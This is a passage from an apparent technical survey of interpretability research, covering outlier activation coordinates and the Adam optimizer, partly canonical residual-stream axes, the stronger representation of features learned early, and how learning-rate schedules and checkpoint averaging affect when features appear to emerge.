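| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | one per coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |

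The first four rows support the claim that Adam causes the outliers, and OrthoAdam barely increases perplexity. The last two rows suggest that Adam is not the only cause. With either ordinary attention or a separate learned scale for each coordinate, the outliers returned even though the optimizer no longer favoured the stored axes.

The separate scales are easier to understand because they make some coordinates different from others regardless of the optimizer. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can form without such scales, but the scales could still be one cause among several.

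The role of ordinary attention is harder to explain, since it doesn't favour any coordinate. Kaul and colleagues regard attention to the first token and the outlier coordinates as unrelated problems, but their results don't fit this well. In longer runs of the GPT-2 model, OrthoAdam with ordinary attention left a kurtosis of 446 at the first token and only 20 at later tokens, so most of the remaining outliers were at the first token. In a Llama 2 model of about the same size, however, OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference even at later tokens, where kurtosis was 169.5 compared with 170.0 under Adam.

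He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found several causes. They average each coordinate's size over many inputs before computing kurtosis, so their measure is 1 when all coordinates are equally large. Lower learning rates reduced the outliers, as did a larger ε, a small constant in Adam's denominator that limits how strongly Adam rescales small gradients. They also tested SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes that it estimates from the gradients. Replacing Adam with SOAP in one 125-million-parameter model cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved perplexity.

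Changing the architecture also reduced the oversized coordinates. He et al. removed the normalisation layers and made other adjustments to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis exceeded 600 in the ordinary model but peaked below 10 in the modified one. Both models used Adam and reached the same loss.

He and colleagues found that kurtosis was highest in layers where activations for different inputs had become very similar, which means that they share a large common component. For activations of a given overall size, this similarity must appear either as unequal coordinates or as correlations between coordinates, and a rotation can convert one into the other. The architecture and the data may therefore create a large shared direction, while the optimizer influences whether it lies along an axis. That would explain why changing either the architecture or the optimizer can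 remove the outliers, though they describe their argument as not fully rigorous.

### What the large values do

If Adam only determines where the large values appear, the values themselves may still have a use. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found persistent outlier coordinates in recent models, including Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. In the largest Qwen3 model, for example, coordinate 1,423 is large for most tokens. The researchers argue that such coordinates control the size of all the others.

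RMSNorm makes this possible because it divides every coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector. In the earlier example, the root mean square is 1 without the outlier and 1.38 with it, so normalisation shrinks the other coordinates from 1 to 0.73 and the outlier to about 22. But Qiu and colleagues found that the learned scale for an outlier coordinate is often tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is 1. Multiplying 22 by 0.006 gives 0.13, so the outlier shrinks the other coordinates but contributes almost nothing itself.

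They tested this with 2-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. The baseline had activations as large as 6,000. Capping activations at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. They then took a model with gates in its attention layers and added a gate after each RMSNorm, which let the model rescale its activations directly. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved by 0.006.

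Qiu and colleagues conclude that the outliers are not artifacts. Their experiments show that the rescaling is useful, but not why it comes from single coordinates. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, so a large value in any direction would shrink the rest equally well. But a separate learned scale for each coordinate can mute that value afterwards only if it sits in a single coordinate. This may be why separate scales brought the outliers back under OrthoAdam. With a single scale, the next weight matrix could ignore the large direction wherever it pointed, so aligning it with an axis would have no benefit.

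The outliers can therefore have a function while their alignment with the axes is at least partly an artifact. Both findings also depend on the model. BERT's outliers vary with token frequency, whereas Qiu and colleagues describe the outliers they studied as largely independent of the input.

### Do ordinary coordinates carry meaning?

The work on outliers concerns a few extreme coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the axes in general are arbitrary, using 12 language models from six families. They recorded two models' activations on 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They then randomly rotated one model's activations and repeated the matching. If the axes were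 arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

Rotating the axes made a small but consistent difference. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones, and the original axes did better in all 12 comparisons. They also matched brain scans of people reading the same sentences slightly better, with correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. They were also a slightly better match for linguistic properties such as grammaticality and ratings of how pleasant a word's meaning is. But a rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better than the original axes, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

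This is evidence against the strong version of the rotation argument, which says that individual coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning. It may still be an effect of the optimizer. Singh points out that Adam treats directions differently but does not depend on the order or sign of the coordinates. The matching procedure ignores order and sign too, so two models trained with Adam could develop similar axes in a different order. De Varda and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. A residual coordinate may receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons, which do have a privileged basis, and come to respond to the same things as those neurons.

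The timing fits an effect of training. In pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, the advantage of the original axes was about 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000 of 143,000. But this would also happen if useful structure slowly became aligned with the axes for a reason unrelated to Adam, and de Varda and colleagues didn't compare optimizers.

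A few outlier coordinates that vary much more than the rest could also produce part of the result, because a random rotation mixes their variation into every axis and makes the other coordinates harder to match. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence because its enormous activations had inflated the effect. Giving every coordinate the same variance before the rotation would show how much of the remaining advantage depends on scale.

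*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) doesn't contradict the small effect that de Varda and colleagues found, although it seems to point the other way. It reports that the residual streams of nine Pythia-70m models with different seeds are related by what look like uniformly random rotations. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed on another, but explained 85–99% of the variance after a fitted rotation. One of the paper's main measures is how far this rotation is from leaving every coordinate in place, and reordering identical axes would be about as far. The measure therefore can't rule out that the models partly share axes in a different order.

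If Adam is responsible for partially canonical axes, they should be weaker in models trained with Muon. This optimizer rescales whole weight matrices along directions derived from the gradient, and it has no preferred axes by Singh's criterion. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for pretraining, so these models could test the prediction. The test won't be perfectly clean, because developers usually keep Adam for embeddings and biases, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes, and embeddings are added directly to the residual stream.

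Switching optimizers only for fine-tuning is a weaker test, because pretraining has already shaped the model's coordinates. Muon has no preferred axes, so nothing in its updates would specifically undo an existing alignment. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam on eight tasks. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four, Adam did on two, and the other two were ties.

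### Damage without a concept

Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are artifacts of the optimizer and don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input. The later work shows how this could be true even though BERT performs badly without coordinate 381. Once a large value appears in some coordinate, normalisation, attention and the next layers all adapt to it during training, so the finished model fails without it.

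Removing the coordinate then disturbs much more than whatever it represents. In the RMSNorm example, setting the outlier to zero makes each of the other 999 coordinates 38% larger after normalisation. Every later computation receives inputs on a scale that didn't occur in training. The model may do worse at grammar, sentence similarity and inference, even if the coordinate contains no information about any of them.

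A gentler intervention would be to replace the coordinate's value with its average over many tokens, which keeps the usual scale and removes only the variation between inputs. If the model still works, it needed the coordinate to be large but not to carry information. If the model fails, the variation matters, though in BERT it might reflect little more than how common each token is.

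## Features learned first are represented more strongly

A network can depend equally on two features of its input and still represent one far more strongly. In experiments on small networks, the stronger feature was usually the one the network learned first. This is a problem for interpretability because many methods treat the strongest patterns in a network's activations as the most important.

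### When two features predict the same label

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of an object with a certain shape, texture and colour. A probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of the untrained networks. Shape was harder to read, and texture was hardest. When two of these properties predicted the label equally well, the trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape, and shape much more clearly than texture, which is the same order as in the untrained networks.

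In a second experiment, a small network could use an easy feature or a hard one that required a nonlinear combination of inputs. The hard feature predicted the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature, even when the easy feature predicted the label only 80% of the time.

These networks didn't need both features, so a weakly represented feature might have been one they weren't using. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues removed this ambiguity by giving each feature the same role, which was to determine its own output. The features were statistically independent, so none helped to predict another. In most experiments, the networks got over 95% of new examples right on every feature.

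They measured the strength of a feature f by the share of the variance in the activations that it explains:

R² = 1 − E‖φ(I) − W f(I)‖² / E‖φ(I)‖²

Here φ(I) is the activation vector for input I after subtracting the average vector, W f(I) is the best linear prediction of φ(I) from the feature's value f(I), and E is an average over inputs. A probe instead predicts the feature's value from the activation vector.

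For a yes-or-no feature, the best prediction is the average activation vector of all inputs with the same answer. If the answer is yes for a fraction p of inputs and the two averages are a distance d apart, the formula becomes

R² = p(1 − p) d² / total variance

The measure therefore depends on how far apart the network places the two groups. A small distance can be enough for perfect accuracy if there is little noise in that direction.

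### An easy feature and a hard one

The main experiment is the one described earlier, with an easy and a hard feature. A fully connected network with four hidden layers received 32 binary inputs (the paper's appendix gives 64). The easy feature was the value of one input, A. The hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd, or (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2. The other inputs were noise.

The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later, but eventually output both perfectly on new inputs. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for around 5%. By the formula above, a tenfold difference in variance means that the easy feature's two groups are about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as far apart as the hard feature's, so a smaller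 push was enough to flip the network's output for the hard feature.

The main runs copied A across four inputs to match the hard feature's four, but this widened the gap only slightly.

The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. In one network examined unit by unit, the units that ended up with the most information about the hard feature had begun with the most about the easy one. Later learning seems to have reused and amplified existing representations. *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reuse in four pretrained vision models. Early changes to the models' representations defined a small subspace, and later changes aligned with it more than with random subspaces. When networks learned different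 early tasks and then trained on identical data, each network's later changes aligned more with the subspace from its own early training than with those from the other networks.

To separate the effects of learning order and difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one. The hard feature started with more variance, but the easy one soon overtook it and finished ahead by a smaller margin than usual. Learning order therefore explains only part of the gap.

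### Several ways to compute the same answer

The rest of the gap seems to come from the number of ways a network can represent a hard feature. Take a simpler case, in which the network must report whether exactly one of X and Y is 1. It could use either of these pairs of hidden units:

| X | Y | Pair 1: "X or Y" | Pair 1: "not both" | Pair 2: "only X" | Pair 2: "only Y" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
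| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output layer can compute the answer by adding the two units and, for pair 1, subtracting 1. If all four inputs are equally common, the answer explains only a third of the variance in either pair, even though the units are used only to compute it. A network that only has to output X can use a single unit equal to X, in which case X explains all of that unit's variance.

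The researchers therefore also measured how much variance all 16 combinations of W, X, Y and Z explained together, which captures any intermediate step that depends only on those inputs. When the network learned both features at once, the easy one still explained much more variance. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard inputs explained slightly more. So the gap closed only when the researchers both trained the hard feature first and counted every combination of the hard inputs.

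The second change favors the hard feature because it counts any trace of the four inputs, including traces the network never uses. Even before training, the 16 combinations of those inputs explained more variance than the easy feature did.

Other evidence on learning order doesn't depend on this measure. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) estimates from the effects of ablation how many units each task uses. Tasks the network learned earlier used more units, with rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.75 for two versions of the estimate. But these tasks may also have been easier.

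Mutlu reversed the order of tasks that were about equally difficult. In one control, both tasks used all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. Networks with matched accuracy still differed, with a CKA similarity of 0.838, where 1 is the maximum. In the main experiment, new linear classifiers trained on the two networks' activations did almost equally well when given 500 examples per digit, so the order had changed how the information was arranged more than how available it was. These comparisons show that order matters, but not that the first task was represented more strongly.

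### Frequency, position and architecture

Lampinen and colleagues also varied how common a feature was. They trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of examples and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than equally difficult common ones, although the networks output all four with perfect accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that common features receive more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier.

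However, part of this effect follows from the features' frequencies alone. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. If the test data had the same proportions as the training data, as the paper's methods imply, a rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance as a common one, even if the network separated the values of each feature equally widely.

In transformers, a feature's position in the output also affected how strongly it was represented. Each transformer read a string of letters and gave eight classifications of it, one after another. Features that came earlier in the output generally explained more of the variance in the last layer before it. This effect comes from position in the output, not from when the model learned the feature. The number of possible answers also affected how much variance a feature explained. In transformers trained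 on English sentences, the identity of a noun, which has many possible answers, explained much more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural.

Different architectures and tasks favoured different features:

| Network | Task | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, end of encoder | properties of bracket strings | nesting depth |
| Transformer, before output | the same | type of the first bracket |
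| Image classifier without skip connections | colour, texture and shape of one object | colour |
| ResNet | the same | shape |
| ResNet | the same, with two irrelevant objects added and two classes per property | colour and texture |

The ResNet that represented shape most strongly is a clear exception to the rule that features learned earlier are stronger. It learned colour first and shape last, but colour dominated its activations only briefly before shape did. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that skip connections may favour features that require combining information from a large area, but skip connections did not have this effect in the fully connected networks.

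The choice of optimizer mattered only with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Without dropout, every optimizer tested gave the easy feature more variance. With moderate dropout, SGD still did, but Adam and several others gave slightly more to the hard feature. This reversal appeared only once training had fully converged. Slightly earlier, when the networks already got 90–95% of new examples right on the hard feature, the easy feature still had more variance. The researchers expect large models to resemble this earlier stage, because developers rarely train them to full convergence. The transformers in the study had roughly the same biases with dropout as without it, even at convergence.

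### What variance-based methods miss

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first few components to make activations easier to plot or understand. In the main experiment, the first two components showed two neat clusters that corresponded to the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one.

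When Lampinen and colleagues replaced a network's activations with their top two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. Each easy feature added to the training task pushed the hard one to a later component.

If learning a feature early tends to increase its variance, PCA and other methods that keep high-variance directions will favour features learned early, regardless of how much the network depends on them.

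Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers measure the distances between a network's activations for different inputs, then correlate these distances with those from another network. Two networks that both computed hard features sometimes looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine distance gave much the same result. Hermann and Lampinen had already found that a network trained on an easy and a hard feature looked almost like one trained on the easy feature alone. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a related measure, so a high score may mean only that two networks share their easiest features.

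The imbalance also affects classifiers trained on a network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained such classifiers to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A probe for dishonesty might rely on a simple feature that happens to accompany dishonesty in its training data. The experiments didn't test such a probe, but the mechanism would be the same.

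Interventions can confirm that a direction affects behaviour, but researchers have to choose which directions to test. Lampinen and colleagues point out in their 2025 follow-up that researchers often choose them with PCA, regression or clustering, and so may never test a weakly represented feature. A strong intervention on one feature can also override other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same behaviour.

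Ignoring variance altogether wouldn't help either, because a network with two outputs can use at most two independent directions in its last hidden layer, and most of the others are noise. The researchers recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking whether the known representations account for all of it. This is feasible for a network with two outputs but much harder for a language model.

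They also accept that "bias" may be the wrong word for the representations themselves, since easy and hard features require different computations. They are mainly concerned about the biased conclusions people draw from the analyses.

### The order in which language models form features

If strength depends partly on learning order, it matters which features a language model forms first. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B with a crosscoder, an SAE variant trained on 32 checkpoints at once. Each feature has a single activation shared by all checkpoints but a separate decoder vector for each one. The length of that vector indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

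Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before then, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000–5,000. Features for induction and for wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

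Claude Sonnet 4 also rated the complexity of 100 features from Pythia-160M on a scale of 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.309, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) similarly describes a shift from features for particular tokens to more abstract detectors of grammatical roles. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that models learn simple skills no later than the skills built from them, and in a similar order across models.

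The timing of individual features is less certain than these results suggest. He et al. fitted a dictionary to Pythia's output embeddings from checkpoints that included the start of training, and found many features that peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the earliest checkpoints, this pattern largely disappeared, although the model was the same. A feature's apparent history therefore depends partly on which checkpoints the researchers include.

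### Variance and importance in larger models

Large models provide some evidence that variance is a poor guide to importance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) studied six language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, two directions carried 90% of the variance, but removing the variation along them did not measurably hurt the model's performance. Pushing activations along the eight highest-variance directions changed the model's predictions about a fifth as much as pushing them equally far along random directions.

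Keeping only the top 32 principal components raised GPT-2's perplexity from 29 to 269. This is weak evidence against PCA, because choosing 32 directions by their effect on the output still gave a perplexity of 236. Predicting the next token well took 70–90% of the available dimensions in all six models, and rare tokens needed the most.

The mismatch also depends on the model. In the last layers of Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5-0.5B, choosing directions by variance worked about as well as choosing them by their effect on the output. GPT-2's largest directions were nearly useless, unlike the easy feature in the toy networks, which was both strong and necessary. Quemy didn't examine when the models learned these directions, so the mismatch may be unrelated to learning order.

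Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, come closer to testing learning order in a language model. They trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, matched features that activated on the same text, and picked out about 50 persistent features in each model. They then removed these features together and compared the increase in loss with the increase from removing a similar number of less persistent features from the same layers. The two groups were similarly broad, meaning that their features activated wherever many narrower features did.

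| Model | Persistent features already present at step 1,000 | Loss increase, persistent | Loss increase, less persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 73% | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-410M | 59% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The difference is clear in the larger model, but the confidence intervals overlap in the smaller one. The definition of persistence also favours early features, because a feature had to be stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start. Features that mark boundaries between bytes of text caused most of the damage. These features may matter because every later computation needs them, in which case the model would depend on them no matter when it learned them.

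This experiment measured importance, not variance, so it doesn't show that early features are represented more strongly than their importance warrants. If early features in language models are more important, favouring them would be less of a mistake than it is in the toy networks. Lampinen and colleagues cite a similar finding in ResNets trained on ImageNet, where simpler features tended to form earlier and matter more to the networks' decisions, though complex features still played a role.

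The implications for SAEs are uncertain too. An SAE learns to minimise squared reconstruction error, and reproducing a feature with 50% of the variance reduces that error about ten times as much as reproducing one with 5%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may therefore neglect weakly represented features that a model needs. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data, most SAEs found almost only the most common features, which is consistent with this suggestion. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a good reconstruction score can also reflect a few enormous activations.

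Existing evidence does not establish that SAEs miss the complex abilities that language models acquire late in training. That conclusion requires that complex features form late, that late features have less variance, and that SAEs miss them because of their lower variance. The evidence for the first step is a modest correlation, and the evidence for the second comes from small networks, with known exceptions. Researchers could test the conclusion directly by adding equally useful and equally common features to a language model's training data at different times, then checking which ones an SAE recovers.

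## Learning-rate schedules, checkpoint averaging and the timing of features

Claims about when a feature or circuit "emerges" usually rest on public checkpoints. Pythia's developers released 154 for each model, many from the start of training and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). OLMo's developers also publish checkpoints. Barez and colleagues present comparisons between checkpoints as a way to study how components drive behaviour. But the learning rate also changes during a run, which can alter the shape of a curve that seems to show a feature forming.

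### How a falling learning rate lowers the loss

The gradient from a small batch of examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. Take a single weight w with loss ½w², whose best value is therefore 0. An SGD step is

w ← (1 − η)w − ηξ

where ξ is noise with variance σ². The gradient pulls the weight towards 0 and the noise knocks it away. The two balance when the variance of w is ησ²/(2 − η), which adds about ησ²/4 to the average loss.

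With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight's variance is 0.053σ². Lowering the rate to 0.01 reduces the variance to 0.005σ², with nearly all of the reduction happening within 200 steps. The weight still fluctuates around the same value, so the reduction doesn't reflect new learning, although it would look like a sudden improvement on a plot of 100,000 steps.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, use a formula that covers a whole schedule. Up to constant factors, the excess loss at step k is

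S(t_k) + Σ_{j<k} K(t_k − t_j) η_j²

Here t_k is the sum of all learning rates before step k, S is the error that remains because the model hasn't learned enough yet, and K is the fraction of the noise from step j that is still present. A lower rate adds less new noise, but it also slows learning and the decay of old noise. For hard tasks, the best schedule therefore keeps the rate high for most of the run and lowers it near the end. Many developers of large models do something similar, holding the rate constant for up to 80% of training. The derivation is for a much simpler kind of model, although earlier work found that the formula also describes language-model pretraining.

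In image classification, a common schedule divided the learning rate by 10 every 30 epochs, and accuracy rose sharply after each cut. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You et al., 2019) argues that noise reduction can't fully explain these jumps, because if a cut only made the network more likely to reach a good minimum, a network with a high rate should sometimes do equally well by chance. This never happened in the paper's experiments.

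This argument is weak for large networks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that in very high dimensions, a noisy process around a minimum stays at a nearly fixed distance from it and almost never returns. You et al. also trained a network on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the sampling noise. Lowering the learning rate then made almost no difference, as the noise explanation predicts.

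Their other evidence is harder to dismiss. They built a dataset with separate simple and complex patterns, and reported that lowering the learning rate improved the learning of the complex ones. A jump after a rate cut may therefore include real learning, but the schedule still determines when it happens. Since most schedules lower the rate over time, they may also be part of the reason simple features tend to form first.

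### Dates that move with the schedule

*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) gives an example of how the learning-rate schedule can affect when networks learn a task. With a learning rate that decayed over 2,000 steps, 3 of 16 networks had solved a memory task by step 2,000. When the decay took 4,000 steps, 11 of 16 networks with the same seeds had solved it by step 2,000. The slower schedule kept the rate higher during the period when networks tend to find the solution.

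The order of two events in training may be more robust than their timing. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports that a model learns which tokens can occur in a context before it learns how frequent they are. With a 384-step warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually, the model took longer to learn which tokens can occur, reaching that point at 187 million training tokens. It learned to identify the most frequent token at 192 million and to rank pairs of tokens by frequency at 256 million. The order stayed the same, but the gap between the first two steps almost disappeared, and the test used only one seed.

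A simple precaution is to plot the schedule on the same graph as the finding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this for Steerling-8B, whose developers gradually increased how much of the text they masked. Scores on two benchmarks peaked shortly before the schedule's midpoint and then declined. The timing suggests that the masking schedule may have caused the decline, but confirming this would take a second run with a different schedule.

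### The final phase of OLMo-2-1B

Developers often finish pretraining with a short phase in which they change the learning rate and the data together. Li and Subramani (2026) studied ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* Eight came from the main stage, which covered about 4 trillion tokens. The other two came from final phases in which the model trained on about 51 billion tokens of curated data while the learning rate decayed.

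For each example of a task, the researchers estimated how much every attention head and MLP block contributed to the answer, and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. "Reuse" is the average share of a circuit's components that appear in at least 95% of the examples' circuits. "Necessity" is the accuracy the model loses without these shared components, minus the accuracy it loses without the same number of random components, divided by its normal accuracy. The necessity figures below use circuits made from the top 30% instead.

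In the multiple-choice task, the model reads what colour an object is and picks the matching option. In the names task, it completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Anna gave a book to".

| Measure | Main stage | After the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, accuracy | 38% | 98% |
| Multiple choice, reuse | 0–15% | 30–33% |
| Names, reuse | 19–26% | 7% |
| Names, necessity | 50–70% | 9–13% |

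The reuse figures for the main stage leave out its early part, when reuse was much higher.

Li and Subramani think the accuracy jumped because the curated data probably emphasises tasks like these. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the names circuit changed. Two additional runs from the last main-stage checkpoint would separate the causes, along with a plain continuation for comparison:

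| | Main-stage data | Curated data |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate held constant | comparison run | effect of the data |
| Learning rate decayed | effect of the schedule | the actual final phase |

If reuse on the names task fell in the bottom-left run, the schedule alone would explain the drop. If it fell only in the bottom-right run, the drop would require both factors. Each run would need several seeds, because reuse also varied between checkpoints of the main stage.

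Even then, a fall in reuse wouldn't show that the model had lost a mechanism. Reuse was highest, at 44–67%, during the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still near chance on most of the tasks. The measured circuits also depend heavily on the method used to find them. In five other models, the circuits that two methods found for the same task were less similar than the circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks.

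### Averaging checkpoints

A test that needs less compute may be possible, because averaging the weights of several checkpoints has nearly the same effect as lowering the learning rate. The noise pushes each checkpoint in a different direction, so much of it cancels in the average. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested averaging on seven tasks, including translation and speech recognition. An average taken in the middle of a run performed about as well as a model from a run with faster decay. Averaging over roughly the last 1% of the planned training steps gave the best results.

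Checkpoint averaging is only partly equivalent to lowering the learning rate. On almost every task, averaging without lowering the rate gave worse final results than lowering it. When the rate had already fallen to zero, averaging added little.

Averaging checkpoints could also change what individual neurons respond to. Suppose a neuron's weight vector is (1, 0) at one checkpoint and (0.5, 0.87) at another. Both vectors have length 1, and they are 60 degrees apart. Their average, (0.75, 0.43), has length 0.87 and points in a direction that neither original had. If the neuron activates when the dot product of its weights and the input exceeds 0.8, it activates on the input (1, 0) at the first checkpoint and on (0.5, 0.87) at the second. With the averaged weights, the dot product is 0.75 for both inputs, so the neuron activates on neither.

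Averaging checkpoints can also change a network's output because its layers interact. Suppose one checkpoint has two layers that multiply the input by 2 and then by 0.5, and another has layers that multiply it by 0.5 and then by 2. Both return the input unchanged, but the averaged network multiplies by 1.25 twice and returns about 1.56 times the input.

Checkpoints from the same 1% of a run are probably much more alike than those in these examples, so the real effect may be small. Ajroldi and colleagues measured performance and didn't examine features. No known study has overturned a published claim about a feature by repeating the analysis after averaging, so this confound is plausible but untested.

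Researchers could easily run the test by averaging several of OLMo-2-1B's public checkpoints from late in the main stage and extracting the names circuit again. If reuse dropped towards 7%, the curated data could not be the cause, since none of those checkpoints had trained on it. If reuse stayed the same, the result would be less informative, because averaging only partly substitutes for decay.

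### Turning points in a random walk

Researchers look for stages of learning by applying PCA to a network's weights from many checkpoints and plotting the first two components against each other. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that a random walk also produces sharp turns in such a plot, so a turn doesn't by itself show that the network entered a new stage.

In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. In very many dimensions, the steps are almost at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two positions depends only on how many steps separate them. All such walks therefore have nearly the same shape. After t of n steps, the position along principal component k is proportional to

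(1/k) · cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The first component holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%, although the walk has no preferred direction. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola that turns exactly halfway through the walk. If the steps shrink over time, as they do when the learning rate falls, the turn comes earlier.

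Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 150,000 steps and plotted the path of its parameters over 1,500 steps from the middle of the run. The plots were almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first principal component held more of the variance, which suggests steady movement in one direction. Smooth curves and a dominant first component are therefore poor evidence of distinct stages in training, though the resemblance doesn't mean the network was learning nothing.

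*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) makes plots of this kind from the models' outputs instead of their weights. Turning points in the plots mark the period when a model comes close to a general solution that it later moves away from. The paper warns that such turning points can be artifacts, and treats its own as meaningful only because the loss on out-of-distribution inputs shows the same trend. This is a good safeguard because the loss doesn't depend on PCA.

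A similar illusion can appear in PCA of a finished network when the inputs have a natural order. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) examines a network's embeddings of the number of protons in an atomic nucleus and considers whether the waves in its plots are such "phantom oscillations". One pattern separates even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness alone wouldn't produce that, because it would place neighbouring numbers close together.

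A more direct check for training paths is to simulate a random walk with the same number of checkpoints and step sizes, then look only for features of the real path that the random walk lacks.

### Decodable, expressed and used

When an ability seems to emerge during training also depends on whether researchers test a model's activations or its answers. Using probes, He and colleagues found word categories in Pythia's output embeddings. They point out that a model's answers pass through these embeddings, which are still changing early in training.

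One experiment tested whether Pythia-6.9B chose "are" over "is" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". By step 512, a probe on the model's final activations could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choices were at chance. Applying output embeddings from other intermediate checkpoints to the same activations did no better. Probing would therefore give an earlier date for this knowledge than testing the model's answers would.

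Pythia's output embeddings changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, which includes the end of the learning-rate warmup at step 1,430. To find out what sets this timing, He and colleagues trained four small models. When they multiplied the learning rate of the output embeddings alone by 0.25, 1 or 4, features peaked at a median step of 128, 64 or 32, respectively. The gap between what a probe could decode and what the model expressed also closed sooner at higher rates, while the models' final losses differed by at most 0.06. This is direct evidence that the learning rate can change a feature's timing with little effect on the finished model's performance, though each setting had only one run.

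Halving the warmup left the median peak at step 64, but this is weaker evidence that the warmup doesn't matter. If the rate rises linearly, halving the warmup doubles the rate at every early step. Since quadrupling the output embeddings' rate halved the peak step, doubling it might move the peak from step 64 to about step 45. The researchers had no checkpoint between steps 32 and 64, so they could have missed such a shift.

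A probe may also decode information that is irrelevant to the model's predictions. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven language models into components at eight checkpoints. They searched for small sets of components that preserved the activations, the predictions of an added decoder, or the model's own predictions. In the table, an error of 1 means the result is no better than replacing every activation with the average.

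| What the components had to preserve | Share kept | Error in the activations | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 |
| Decoder's predictions | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.47 |
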